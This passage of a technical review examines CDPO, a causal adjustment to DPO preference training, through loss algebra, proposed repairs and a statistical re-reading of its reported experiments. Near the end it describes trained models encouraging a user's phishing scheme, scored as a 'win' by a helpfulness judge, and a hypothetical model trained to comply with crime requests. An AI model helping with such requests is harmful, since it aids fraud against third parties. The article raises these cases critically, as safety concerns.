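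The bound also changes how much each context affects the training update. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, the model's probability that the rejected answer wins. A pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. CDPO applies this weight separately in each context. In the example, the weight is 0.1 in the helpful context and 0.8 in the harmless one, a ratio of 8 to 1. Under the exact likelihood, the ratio would be about 1.8 to 1.

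A trainer could use the exact likelihood instead of the bound, since both depend on the same margins. The bound is more convenient because it splits into one term per context, so the trainer can process the contexts one at a time and add up the gradients. With the exact likelihood, the trainer needs all the margins before weighting any of them.

Sampling is another reason to prefer the bound. Le and colleagues note that random samples of contexts give unbiased gradients. This holds for the CDPO loss but not for the interventional likelihood, because the logarithm of a sampled average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. The bias shrinks as more contexts are sampled, and it would not arise in HH-RLHF, where CDPO uses both contexts every time.

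### The algorithm

The inputs are a reference model, a list of contexts, a number $K$ of contexts to use at a time, and a dataset of preference pairs. Training starts from a copy of the reference model and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. Draw $K$ contexts from $p(u)$, or take the full list if it is short. All the pairs in the batch share these contexts.
3. For each context, insert its text into every prompt. Compute the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under both the model in training and the reference model.
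4. Average the $K$ implicit rewards of each answer.
5. Compute $-\log\sigma(m_u)$ for each pair in each context, then average over contexts and pairs. The result is the loss.
6. Record the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher average reward.
7. Update the model in the direction that reduces the loss.

The reference model receives the context too, because the implicit reward should measure what training changed. If only the trained model received it, the log-ratio would also include the effect of mentioning a subreddit in the prompt.

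In the algorithm, the loss in step 5 uses the separate margins. The averaged reward from step 4 contributes only to the accuracy figure in step 6, although Le and colleagues describe it as the reward that preference optimisation uses. Because of the averaging, the accuracy figure can hide disagreement between contexts. In the lock example, A's average reward exceeds B's by 0.41, so a label favouring A counts as a correct prediction even though B has the higher reward in the harmless context.

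Step 2 ignores the context a pair came from, which the algorithm's dataset doesn't record. Each example contains only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, one post in SHP's cooking subreddit asks how to separate raspberries into individual seeds. CDPO may train on that post with the legal-advice subreddit's name in the prompt but keep the cooking voters' label. The adjustment formula requires the preference that legal-advice voters would have had, so it is doubtful that this procedure carries out the adjustment.

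Le and colleagues insert the context at the "boundary positions" of the prompt, but they do not give its wording or specify which end they mean. The position could matter because they limit prompts to 256 tokens, while Stanford's documentation reports SHP examples of up to about 10,000 tokens. If the context goes at the end and the trainer adds it before shortening a long post, the trainer could cut it off.

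They also do not explain which context, if any, they insert when the trained model generates answers. Users do not normally state an annotation task or a subreddit, and the derivation gives a best model for each context but not a single best model for all of them. If the reference model gives the same probabilities in every context, the best model for the average reward is the weighted geometric mean of the context-specific models, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. But sampling exactly from this combined model would be impractical, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer.

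### Which contexts to use, and how to weight them

The contexts are HH-RLHF's two tasks and SHP's 18 subreddits. In SHP's data files, the "domain" field contains the subreddit joined to the name of the training, validation or test split. A careful implementation would need to remove the split name.

Le and colleagues recommend choosing contexts from knowledge of how the data were collected. Their candidates include metadata, characteristics of the prompt and "response-level attributes" that influence the prompts, answers and labels together. Among these attributes, the system that wrote the answers can be a legitimate context because it is settled before the answers exist. Answer length cannot be used this way because it is part of the answer, and nobody could observe how people would judge the same text at a different length.

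They exclude post-treatment variables, which the prompt and answers help to cause. If such a variable is a collider, meaning it has two or more causes, adjusting for it can create a false association. For example, a Reddit comment may attract many replies because it is good or because it appears near the top of the page. Among comments with the same number of replies, the weaker ones tend to have been more visible. Visibility also brings votes, so adjusting for the number of replies would make weak comments seem more popular on their merits than they are.

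SHP contains several variables to avoid. The labels come from the comments' scores, so a model that received both scores in its prompt could predict the label without using the answers. The two posting times together would also reveal the label, because SHP keeps only pairs in which the later comment won. A rule against post-treatment variables would not exclude posting times, since they precede the votes.

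CDPO also requires a choice of weights $p(u)$. When there are few contexts, Le and colleagues weight them equally. Each of the two tasks in HH-RLHF therefore gets a weight of one half, although by Bai and colleagues' count, about 73% of the comparisons in the original collection came from the helpfulness task. In the lock example, changing the weights from 50:50 to 73:27 would raise the adjusted preference for A from 0.55 to 0.71. Equal weights are defensible if a developer cares equally about both tasks, but they do not reflect how common each task is in the data.

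For SHP, Le and colleagues sample subreddits from $p(u)$ but don't specify whether this distribution is uniform. The engineering subreddit contributes 62,888 of the 385,563 pairs (16%) and the social science subreddit contributes 3,041 (0.8%), whereas uniform sampling would draw each of them 5.6% of the time.

Their main SHP experiments use four sampled subreddits at a time, and they also try two and six. They justify using a subset by citing the principle that an analyst need not adjust for every confounder if the chosen ones block the backdoor paths. That principle is about which variables to include, but the subreddit is a single variable with 18 values, so leaving out some of its values requires a different argument. Random sampling provides one, because over many batches each subreddit appears with a frequency close to $p(u)$.

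### Computing cost and code

CDPO evaluates every pair $K$ times, so it needs about $K$ times as many forward and backward passes as DPO. For a batch of four pairs, DPO evaluates two answers per pair under two models, or 16 sequences. CDPO evaluates 64 with four contexts and 288 with all 18 subreddits. It needs no additional model in memory.

Le and colleagues report that each DPO run takes about 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, and that training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of contexts. This table applies that rule to their datasets.

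| Setting | Contexts per pair | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 1.5 hours |
| CDPO on HH-RLHF | 2 | 3 hours |
| CDPO on SHP, sampled | 4 | 6 hours |
| CDPO on SHP, all subreddits | 18 | 27 hours |

These costs are modest for the models in the experiments, which have at most 3 billion parameters. Quadrupling the cost of a much larger run would be harder to justify, especially if the developer could spend the extra money collecting comparisons from randomly assigned annotators.

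CDPO appears to have no public code. The paper, by Le and colleagues, links to code for its two baselines, DPO and β-DPO (a variant that adjusts $\beta$ for each batch), but not for its own method. The paper's ACL Anthology page offers only the PDF and a checklist. The public code for CausalDPO, a similarly named recommendation method from Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), implements a different algorithm.

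The training settings suggest that Le and colleagues adapted the original DPO code. They name the same "BasicTrainer" and use the same optimiser, 150 warm-up steps and default $\beta$ of 0.1, but with a batch of 4 pairs instead of 64 and half the learning rate.

That code, from Rafailov and colleagues, includes loaders for HH-RLHF and SHP. For each prompt, a loader returns the answers, the preference pairs and a target for supervised fine-tuning, but no context. The published algorithm could use these loaders unchanged, because it needs only a list of possible contexts. The loaders would need an extra field to match each label with the subreddit or task that produced it. Without the experiments' code, outsiders cannot tell whether the experiments followed the published algorithm or tracked each pair's own context.

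## Does averaging over contexts remove the confounding?

Backdoor adjustment changes the preference for answer A in the lock-opening example from 0.27 to 0.55, so a method that makes this adjustment should give 0.55. CDPO as published gives 0.27, the same as plain DPO. Le and colleagues do not check this. The argument below is original analysis that uses only their loss function and some short algebra.

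### Labels from the wrong context

Only labels from the helpful task can show that its annotators choose A 90% of the time. CDPO puts each task's name into every prompt in turn but keeps the original label, so it also counts a harmless-task annotator's label as evidence about the helpful task.

Let $q$ be the share of all labels on this comparison that favour A, let $v$ be the inserted context, and let $m_v$ be the margin of A over B with $v$ in the prompt. The choice of $v$ has nothing to do with where the pair came from, so the share of labels for A is $q$ whichever context the prompt contains. The average loss on the comparison is

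$$\sum_v p(v)\Big[-q\log\sigma(m_v)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(m_v)\big)\Big]$$

If the model is flexible enough to fit each $m_v$ separately, the derivative of the loss with respect to $m_v$ is $p(v)\,(\sigma(m_v)-q)$. Each term of the loss is convex, so the minimum is where $\sigma(m_v)=q$ for every context that the algorithm uses, which is the same result as plain DPO. The model prefers A with probability 0.27 under both "helpful" and "harmless", so any average of the two is also 0.27.

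Training would even move a model away from the true preferences of 0.9 and 0.2, because a model with those preferences has an average loss of 1.15 on this comparison, whereas a model that gives 0.27 in both contexts has a loss of 0.58.

The adjustment formula in the CDPO paper is correct, but the derivation of the loss treats the recorded labels as draws from the interventional preference. They are draws from the observational preference, so maximum likelihood reproduces that preference instead. Replacing the Jensen's inequality step with the exact interventional likelihood would not fix this. The loss would then depend only on the average preference across contexts, and its minimum would still be where that average equals $q$.

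No other loss would help if the dataset doesn't record the context of each label. A second dataset, in which annotators in both tasks choose A 27% of the time, would contain the same prompts, answers and labels in the same proportions, but its adjusted preference would be 0.27. A procedure that receives only prompts, answers and labels must return the same value for both datasets, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

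The adjustment also fails for real language models, which are less flexible than the one in this proof because what they learn from one prompt affects their behaviour on others. The inserted context is unrelated to the labels on every prompt in the dataset, so a model cannot learn from them that "helpful" calls for different judgements from "harmless". The borrowed labels may also be badly misleading. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly to evaluate one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other.

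### Why CDPO might still beat DPO

CDPO could still improve a model. Training on the same pair with different insertions resembles data augmentation. The model has to rank the answers correctly whatever the extra words are, which may reduce its reliance on incidental details of the prompt. Averaging implicit rewards over several contexts when measuring accuracy could also help, as averaging noisy predictions usually does. Both effects are forms of regularisation, and neither requires the context to be a confounder.

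Researchers could separate these explanations with a placebo test, in which they replace the subreddit names with irrelevant phrases, such as days of the week, and train again. If accuracy rose by as much as before, the gain would not depend on the subreddit information.

Released code could disprove the argument about labels if it attached each pair's own task or subreddit. But CDPO is unlikely to use only that context, because its reported training time grows in proportion to the number of contexts, while a pair with only its own context needs a single pass. In HH-RLHF, CDPO uses both tasks for every pair, and only one of them can be the task that produced the label.

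### Keeping each label with its own context

One repair is to insert only the context that each pair came from. If $u$ is that context, the loss on a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(m_u)$. All the labels seen with "helpful" now come from the helpful task, so the same algebra gives a preference of 0.9 under "helpful" and 0.2 under "harmless". Each pair needs one pass, as in DPO.

To combine these two preferences, Le and colleagues average the implicit rewards over contexts, which they say implements backdoor adjustment at the level of rewards. In the lock example it does not, even with the right labels. The average reward difference of 0.41 corresponds to a preference of 0.60, while backdoor adjustment gives 0.55.

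The two averages differ because the same change in probability requires a larger change in reward when the preference is already strong. Moving a preference from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, takes twice as large a change in reward as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. Averaging rewards therefore gives more influence to strong preferences, and here the helpful task has the stronger preference.

A trainer who wants one model that works without a context needs a second stage. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging their rewards, relabelling the data with the result and then running DPO. A DPO model trained with each pair's own context could supply those rewards instead. The new labels could be fractions, such as 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, and DPO would reproduce them. Using 0.55 and 0.45 would give the backdoor target, so at this stage choosing between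 the two averages only changes how the labels are calculated. The second stage requires another training run and an evaluation of every pair in every context.

Shirali and colleagues also found a single loss that learns the average reward directly, but it requires data in which every type of user labels every pair. The loss keeps only the pairs on which all types agree and multiplies the margin by the number of types. In the lock example, independent labels from the two tasks would agree on A in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and on B in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. A is therefore chosen in 69% of the agreements, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.81. Dividing by the number of tasks, two, gives the average difference of 0.41.

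The loss discards the other 74% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must discard every pair on which people disagree. They tested their loss on Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF comparisons relabelled according to three artificial length preferences. The trained model's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for DPO. The gain is modest given that the method needs labels from everyone.

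### Weighting the pairs

Another repair leaves the prompt alone and weights each pair in the ordinary DPO loss by

$$w = \frac{p(u)}{p(u\mid x,y_1,y_2)}$$

The numerator is how common the pair's context is overall, and the denominator is how common it is for this comparison. In the lock example, a pair from the helpful task gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a pair from the harmless task gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted share of labels that favour A is

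$$\frac{0.1\times 5\times 0.9 \;+\; 0.9\times 0.56\times 0.2}{0.1\times 5 \;+\; 0.9\times 0.56} = 0.55$$

The result is general because averaging over the contexts in which a comparison occurs multiplies each context's weight by $p(u\mid x,y_1,y_2)$. This cancels that weight's denominator and leaves $p(u)$ times the preference in that context. Summing over contexts gives the backdoor formula. The weights for any one comparison average to 1, so weighting does not change how much that comparison counts relative to others. This relative influence matters when the model is too limited to fit every comparison.

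Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting, and it has a close precedent in recommender systems. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) applies such weights to a pairwise ranking loss with the same logistic form as DPO's. People can click only on items they were shown, so each item's weight depends on the probability of showing it. When that probability is small, a few large weights can dominate the estimate.

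DPO would face the same difficulty. Each helpful-task label on the lock prompt counts nine times as much as a harmless-task label. With 100 labels and these fixed weights, the standard error of the adjusted preference is about 0.078, versus 0.044 for the unweighted share. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. A cap of 2 would give a preference of 0.40, so B would win again.

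The trainer must estimate the denominator, for example with a classifier that predicts the task from the prompt and both answers. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025), which concerns predicting outcomes under different treatments, obtains each case's estimate from a model fitted without that case. The same precaution is important here because a classifier that had memorised its training pairs would assign each one's own task a probability near 1. Every weight would then be near 0.5, and the method would reduce to plain DPO.

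The same paper explains why combining the two repairs would be pointless. Weights that depend only on a flexible model's inputs do not change its best fit. Once the task is in the prompt, the model learns 0.9 and 0.2 with or without weights. Weighting adjusts for the task only because the model's input does not show which task a pair came from.

### When a prompt occurs in only one task

Both repairs assume that the comparison can occur in both tasks. If only harmless-task workers ever enter the lock prompt, their preference is still 0.2, but the data contain no helpful-task label for that prompt. The helpful-task preference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the adjusted preference could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. Since that range includes values both below and above 0.5, the data do not determine which answer should win.

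| Procedure | Preference for A, prompt in both tasks | Preference for A, prompt in harmless task only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| CDPO as published | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Own context, then average the rewards | 0.60 | Undetermined |
| Own context, then average the probabilities | 0.55 | Undetermined |
| Weighted DPO | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Training with each pair's own context still produces an estimate for the helpful task, because a language model always assigns some probability to each answer, but that estimate is extrapolated from other prompts. Weighting's failure is harder to notice because it returns the harmless-task preference without any extrapolation or warning. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* makes the general point that weighting cannot supply outcomes where there is no overlap.

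The average weight is a partial check. It should be 1, but it falls to 0.5 when there are two equally common tasks and each prompt belongs to only one. With 18 subreddits, equal target weights and no overlap, it would be about 0.06.

This situation is probably typical in HH-RLHF. Workers wrote very different prompts for the two tasks, so the same prompt is unlikely to appear in both, apart from a few generic openings.

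An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* shows how much this can matter. They used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that every comparison had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the objective of the person judging it. At 50% there is no confounding, and at 100% the data are the same as in the original dataset. Three reward models received the correct objective with each label, as in the first repair.

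With a 100% match, all three models scored just below 55% accuracy on mismatched examples, such as a red-teaming prompt judged for helpfulness, where guessing would score 50%. So having the true context of every label was not enough for good accuracy on these examples. All three models improved on them as the match weakened and the training data included more of the missing combinations.

The model's design also mattered when there was some overlap. Appending the objective to the input, the design closest to putting it in a prompt, worked worst. A shared representation with a separate output for each objective did significantly better, and adding a penalty for representations that reveal the objective helped further, especially when confounding was strong. These were reward models and the extra labels were synthetic, so the accuracies may not carry over to DPO trained on human judgements,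 but the need for overlap does because it comes from the data.

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing labels. Helpfulness workers could label a sample of red-teaming conversations, and red-teaming workers could label a sample of ordinary requests. Even a modest sample would be enough to check whether a model extrapolates accurately.

### Is the adjusted preference the right target?

So far the adjusted preference has served as the correct answer. For some prompts it is plainly a worse target than the observational one.

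Suppose a request for help with a serious crime is paired with two answers, one that complies and one that refuses. 98% of the comparisons between them come from the harmless task, where 5% of annotators prefer the compliant answer, and the rest come from the helpful task, where 90% do. The observational preference for compliance is then about 0.07, and weighting the tasks equally raises it to 0.475. At $\beta=0.1$, and with a reference model that assigns the two answers equal probability, a model fully trained on the adjusted preference would comply with 27% of such requests, whereas one trained with plain DPO would almost never comply. If the weights instead followed the 73:27 split between helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons in the original HH-RLHF collection, the adjusted preference would be 0.67, and the model would comply almost every time.

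Results from Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest this danger is real. They trained reward models on different parts of HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |

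Mixing in helpfulness judgements made the reward model much more likely to favour a harmful answer. The combined model used the pooled data without adjustment. Adjustment would give helpfulness judgements even more weight on prompts that come mostly from red-teaming, so it could plausibly push the rate of favouring harmful answers above 25%, although the experiment did not test this.

The link between prompt and task is useful information in such cases. Anthropic's workers applied a safety standard mainly to conversations in which someone sought something harmful, which is where most people would want it. Bai and colleagues report that preference models trained on both datasets learned to favour helpfulness when appropriate and polite refusal of harmful requests. A single model can learn this only because the two kinds of judgement tend to come with different kinds of prompt, an association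 that full adjustment is meant to remove.

The average makes more sense when the association comes only from how the data were collected. A hospital that plans to give the medical chatbot to patients has no reason to keep the link between technical wording and doctors' tastes, and would do better with weights that match its patients. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy for everybody may be necessary when the model cannot tell users apart, or preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

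They favour averaging rewards because the resulting ranking does not depend on arbitrary features of the reward scale. Comparisons reveal each group's rewards only up to a constant, so adding 10 to one group's rewards changes no preference. Yet it can change the ranking under a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off group". They accept that a reward function may not exist in some settings, in which case the objective would have to use choice probabilities, as the backdoor formula does. They regard the choice of aggregation as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

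Kobalczyk and van der Schaar emphasise preferences within each group more, since a model tuned to the average may serve some groups badly. A developer can keep these preferences separate by training with each pair's own context and supplying a context when the model is in use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that connects machine learning with voting theory, describes a similar arrangement as a committee of aligned behaviours with a rule for selecting which one to deploy. For doctors and patients, the rule could simply be to ask users who they are. Letting users choose between "helpful" and "harmless" would be reckless, because the people with the worst intentions would choose "helpful". The developer would have to make that choice based on the content of the request.

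There is also an option between full adjustment and none. A developer can keep the mix of contexts in which each prompt occurs and adjust only for differences in the answers. The weight becomes

$$w = \frac{p(u\mid x)}{p(u\mid x,y_1,y_2)}$$

This corresponds to intervening on the two answers while leaving the prompt, and the people who send it, as they are. It would suit HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's later, more polished models supplied many more of the answers in the helpfulness task. Safety judgements would still dominate on dangerous requests. Suppose a prompt is equally common in both tasks, but 80% of the comparisons between two polished answers come from the helpfulness task. The weights would be 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the comparisons from the helpfulness task and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for those from the other task.

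This target also needs a weaker assumption, that the answers are possible in every context where the prompt occurs. If a prompt belongs to a single task, both probabilities are 1 and so is the weight. In SHP, every post belongs to a single subreddit, so every weight is 1. Plain DPO therefore has no confounding by subreddit if the goal is to learn the preferences of the community where a question was asked.

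## Does CDPO beat DPO in experiments?

In Le and colleagues' experiments, CDPO predicted human choices better than DPO with every model and dataset, and its generated answers usually won slightly more often. Most of these gains are small compared with the likely sampling error. The tests also could not show whether CDPO removes confounding.

### Models, baselines and measures

Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are small models with roughly 0.5, 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass over HH-RLHF or SHP with DPO, β-DPO or CDPO. Their published settings don't include a supervised fine-tuning stage, which normally comes before DPO. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which also applies DPO to HH-RLHF, first fine-tunes on the chosen answers.

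*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets $\beta$ for each batch, raising it when the batch's average margin is above the running average and lowering it when it is below. It also keeps only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with typical margins, because extreme margins may indicate uninformative pairs or wrong labels.

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. Random guessing would score 0.5. Le and colleagues say they compute it with the standard DPO reward, but if they followed their published algorithm at test time, they compared CDPO's average prediction over several contexts with a single prediction from DPO.

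Win rate measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's generated answer to the dataset's chosen answer. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Le and colleagues mainly use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and they average the results over four sampling temperatures from 0.25 to 1.0, which control how random the generated text is.

### Reward accuracy

| Dataset | Model | DPO | β-DPO | CDPO | CDPO's gain over DPO (points) |
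|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5859 | 0.5469 | 0.6445 | 5.9 |
| SHP | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.6055 | 0.5586 | 0.6367 | 3.1 |
| SHP | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5859 | 0.5586 | 0.6445 | 5.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5742 | 0.5313 | 0.5820 | 0.8 |
| HH-RLHF | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.5820 | 0.5859 | 0.6016 | 2.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.6016 | 0.5898 | 0.6289 | 2.7 |

CDPO has the highest accuracy in all six rows, with larger gains on SHP. All the scores are low compared with models built specifically to predict preferences. One such model, with 780 million parameters, scored 72.0% on SHP's test data, according to Stanford's documentation. On HH-RLHF, an ensemble of five reward models in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reached 67%. The comparison is rough because the training and test conditions differ, but it leaves open the possibility that better tuning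 would improve plain DPO as much as CDPO does.

β-DPO does surprisingly badly here, with lower accuracy than DPO in five of the six rows. In their own experiments on HH-RLHF, Wu and colleagues found that it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Batch size may explain some of the difference. They used batches of 64 pairs, whereas Le and colleagues used batches of four, and an average over four margins is a noisy basis for setting $\beta$. Wu and colleagues also tried setting $\beta$ separately for each pair. On a dataset in which 40% of the pairs had a much weaker rejected answer, this cut the win rate to 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for plain DPO and 34.9% for adjustment by batch. So β-DPO may not have been a strong baseline in the CDPO experiments.

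Le and colleagues also varied the number of subreddits that CDPO samples at a time on SHP, which is four in the main experiments:

| Subreddits at a time | Qwen2.5-0.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6289 | 0.6406 | 0.6328 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.6445 | 0.6367 | 0.6445 | 0.642 |
| 6 | 0.6328 | 0.6445 | 0.6289 | 0.635 |

The results show no trend with the number of subreddits sampled, and the theory does not predict one. CDPO draws new subreddits for every batch, so the number doesn't change the expected loss, and sampling more only makes each update less noisy. Sampling two gives most of the gain with half the compute of four. A run with one random subreddit per batch would have been more informative, since it would use about as much compute as DPO.

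### Win rates depend on the judge

| Judge | Dataset | Model | DPO | β-DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.565 | 0.566 | **0.568** |
| Qwen2.5-32B | HH-RLHF | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.547 | 0.563 | **0.568** |
| Qwen2.5-32B | HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | **0.599** | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SHP | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.527 | 0.530 | **0.545** |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SHP | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.528 | 0.532 | **0.550** |
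| Qwen2.5-32B | SHP | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.550 | 0.537 | **0.555** |
| OpenChat-3.5 | HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.576 | **0.582** | 0.580 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.566 | 0.580 | **0.583** |
| Mistral-7B | SHP | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.494 | 0.527 | **0.577** |
| Mistral-7B | SHP | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.482 | 0.572 | **0.622** |

With the main judge, CDPO has the highest win rate in five of six settings, leading DPO by at most 2.2 points and the better baseline by at most 1.8. The exception is Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF, where CDPO has the best reward accuracy of the three methods but the worst win rate. β-DPO also has lower reward accuracy than DPO in five of six settings but a higher win rate in five of six. How accurately a model ranks two existing answers therefore appears to be a poor guide to the quality of the answers it writes, at least for differences of this size.

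The choice of judge affects the results more than the choice of method. For Qwen2.5-3B on SHP, CDPO leads DPO by half a point when Qwen2.5-32B is the judge and by 14 points when Mistral-7B is. For the same model on HH-RLHF, CDPO comes last with one judge and first with the other. Le and colleagues describe the rankings as generally aligned with their main findings. That is true of the direction in most rows, but a 14-point lead that almost vanishes with a larger judge needs an explanation. They do not report answer lengths or say whether they swapped the order in which they presented the answers to the judge, and either length or order could influence a judge.

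The judge can rate nearly identical replies differently. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asks for a charity to support in a niece's name. DPO and CDPO both suggest a local animal shelter or a children's charity, in replies that differ by two words. The judge rates DPO's reply below the dataset's answer and CDPO's above it.

The other sample conversation shows a problem with the evaluation: the judge is told only to pick the more helpful response, even though part of HH-RLHF consists of attempts to provoke harmful replies. A user who wants to run phishing scams asks whether a tool for the purpose is easy to use, and all three trained models go along with the request. The judge prefers CDPO's encouraging reply to the dataset's answer, which at least mentions the law, and the appendix presents this as a win for CDPO. On prompts like this, a higher win rate may mean a less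 safe model. Separate results for the two tasks, each with a suitable question for the judge, would have shown whether CDPO improved on one while getting worse on the other.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

Le and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used to measure reward accuracy, but they probably tested each model on 256. All 24 of their separate accuracies are multiples of 1/256, to the four decimal places given. For example, 0.5859 is 150/256 and 0.6445 is 165/256. Only about one in 39 four-digit decimals has this property, so coincidence is not plausible. If they did use 256 pairs, CDPO ranked 15, 8 and 15 more pairs correctly than DPO on SHP, and 2, 5 and 7 more on HH-RLHF.

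*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 0.6 on 256 pairs, this is 3.1 percentage points. If DPO and CDPO had been tested on different sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points, and even a gain of 5.9 points would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

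That calculation is too pessimistic if both methods faced the same pairs, as seems likely. Some pairs are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, and a paired test removes this shared variation. One such test is McNemar's, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models on the same sentences. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only CDPO ranks correctly and $c$ the number that only DPO does. The statistic is

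$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and it must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. The published accuracies reveal $b-c$ but not $b+c$, the number of pairs on which the two models disagree. A lead of 15 pairs is significant if they disagree on at most 51 of the 256, or about a fifth. A lead of 8 requires at most 12 disagreements, and a lead of 7 at most 9. Leads of 2 and 5 cannot be significant however rarely the models disagree.

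Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, the two gains of 5.9 points on SHP are each 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wang expects closely related models to agree more often, so the noise may be lower here.

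Averaging the results across the three models strengthens the evidence slightly. On SHP, CDPO's average gain is 4.9 points, which is between 1.6 and 2.8 standard errors, depending on how correlated the three results are. On HH-RLHF, the average gain is 1.8 points, which is at most one standard error. The improvement on SHP is therefore probably real, but the HH-RLHF gains could easily be due to chance.

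The test with different numbers of subreddits gives some further support to the SHP result. Its nine CDPO runs all ranked between 161 and 165 pairs correctly, compared with 150 to 155 for DPO. This consistency suggests that random variation in training doesn't affect CDPO's score much. But the runs presumably shared the same 256 test pairs, so they don't show how CDPO would do on other pairs.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures, for two reasons. Several SHP pairs can come from one Reddit post and share a comment, so 256 pairs may contain less information than 256 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. CDPO is also compared with a baseline twelve times on accuracy alone, and running a separate test for every pair of models creates a multiple-comparisons problem (*Statistical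 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

More test data would resolve much of this with little extra effort. HH-RLHF has 8,552 test pairs and SHP has 18,409. By Wang's rule, about 4,700 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

The win rates are harder to assess because the number of prompts is unknown. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* uses 500 test prompts at each temperature, with the same prompts for every method. With that many prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 points at a single temperature. Averaging over four temperatures would reduce this, but by less than half if the prompts were the same at each temperature. Most of CDPO's leads with the main judge would then be within about one standard error of zero.

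### Missing controls

A larger test set would still not show that CDPO removes confounding. The held-out pairs come from the same sources as the training pairs, with the same link between context and comparison, so the observational preference is the best possible predictor of their labels. In the lock-opening example, 73% of labels favour answer B, so a model that prefers B will match 73% of held-out labels, while a model that has learned the adjusted preference of 0.55 for A will match only 27%. Successful adjustment would lower accuracy on such prompts, so CDPO's higher accuracy must have another source, such as the regularising effect of varied prompts.

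Testing the causal claim requires data in which the link between context and comparison has changed. For HH-RLHF, researchers could repeat Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on mismatched prompts and objectives, with DPO and CDPO in place of the reward models. For SHP, they could train without several subreddits and test on those, although this would measure generalisation to new communities more than adjustment for known ones.

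An even simpler check, which needs no new training, is to compare CDPO's accuracy on cooking posts when the prompt names the cooking subreddit and when it names the legal one. If CDPO had learned how communities differ, accuracy should be higher with the cooking subreddit's name. If the name made no difference, the model would have learned to ignore it, as the algebra of the loss implies.

Le and colleagues also report no placebo run with irrelevant phrases, which would control for CDPO's extra computation as well. Giving DPO four passes over the data would be a less useful control on SHP, because models easily overfit when the same comment appears in many pairs, according to Stanford's documentation.

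They also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, which affect the order of the data and, in CDPO, the choice of contexts. Wang lists training seeds as another source of noise, which the standard errors above don't include. With only one DPO run per setting, part of the gap could be due to an unlucky seed in the DPO run.

No independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026, and the lack of public code makes replication harder. Compute is not much of an obstacle, since at the reported speeds, running DPO, CDPO with four subreddits, and a four-phrase placebo with five seeds each would take about 68 hours per model on one H100.

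## What can be done when the confounder was not recorded?

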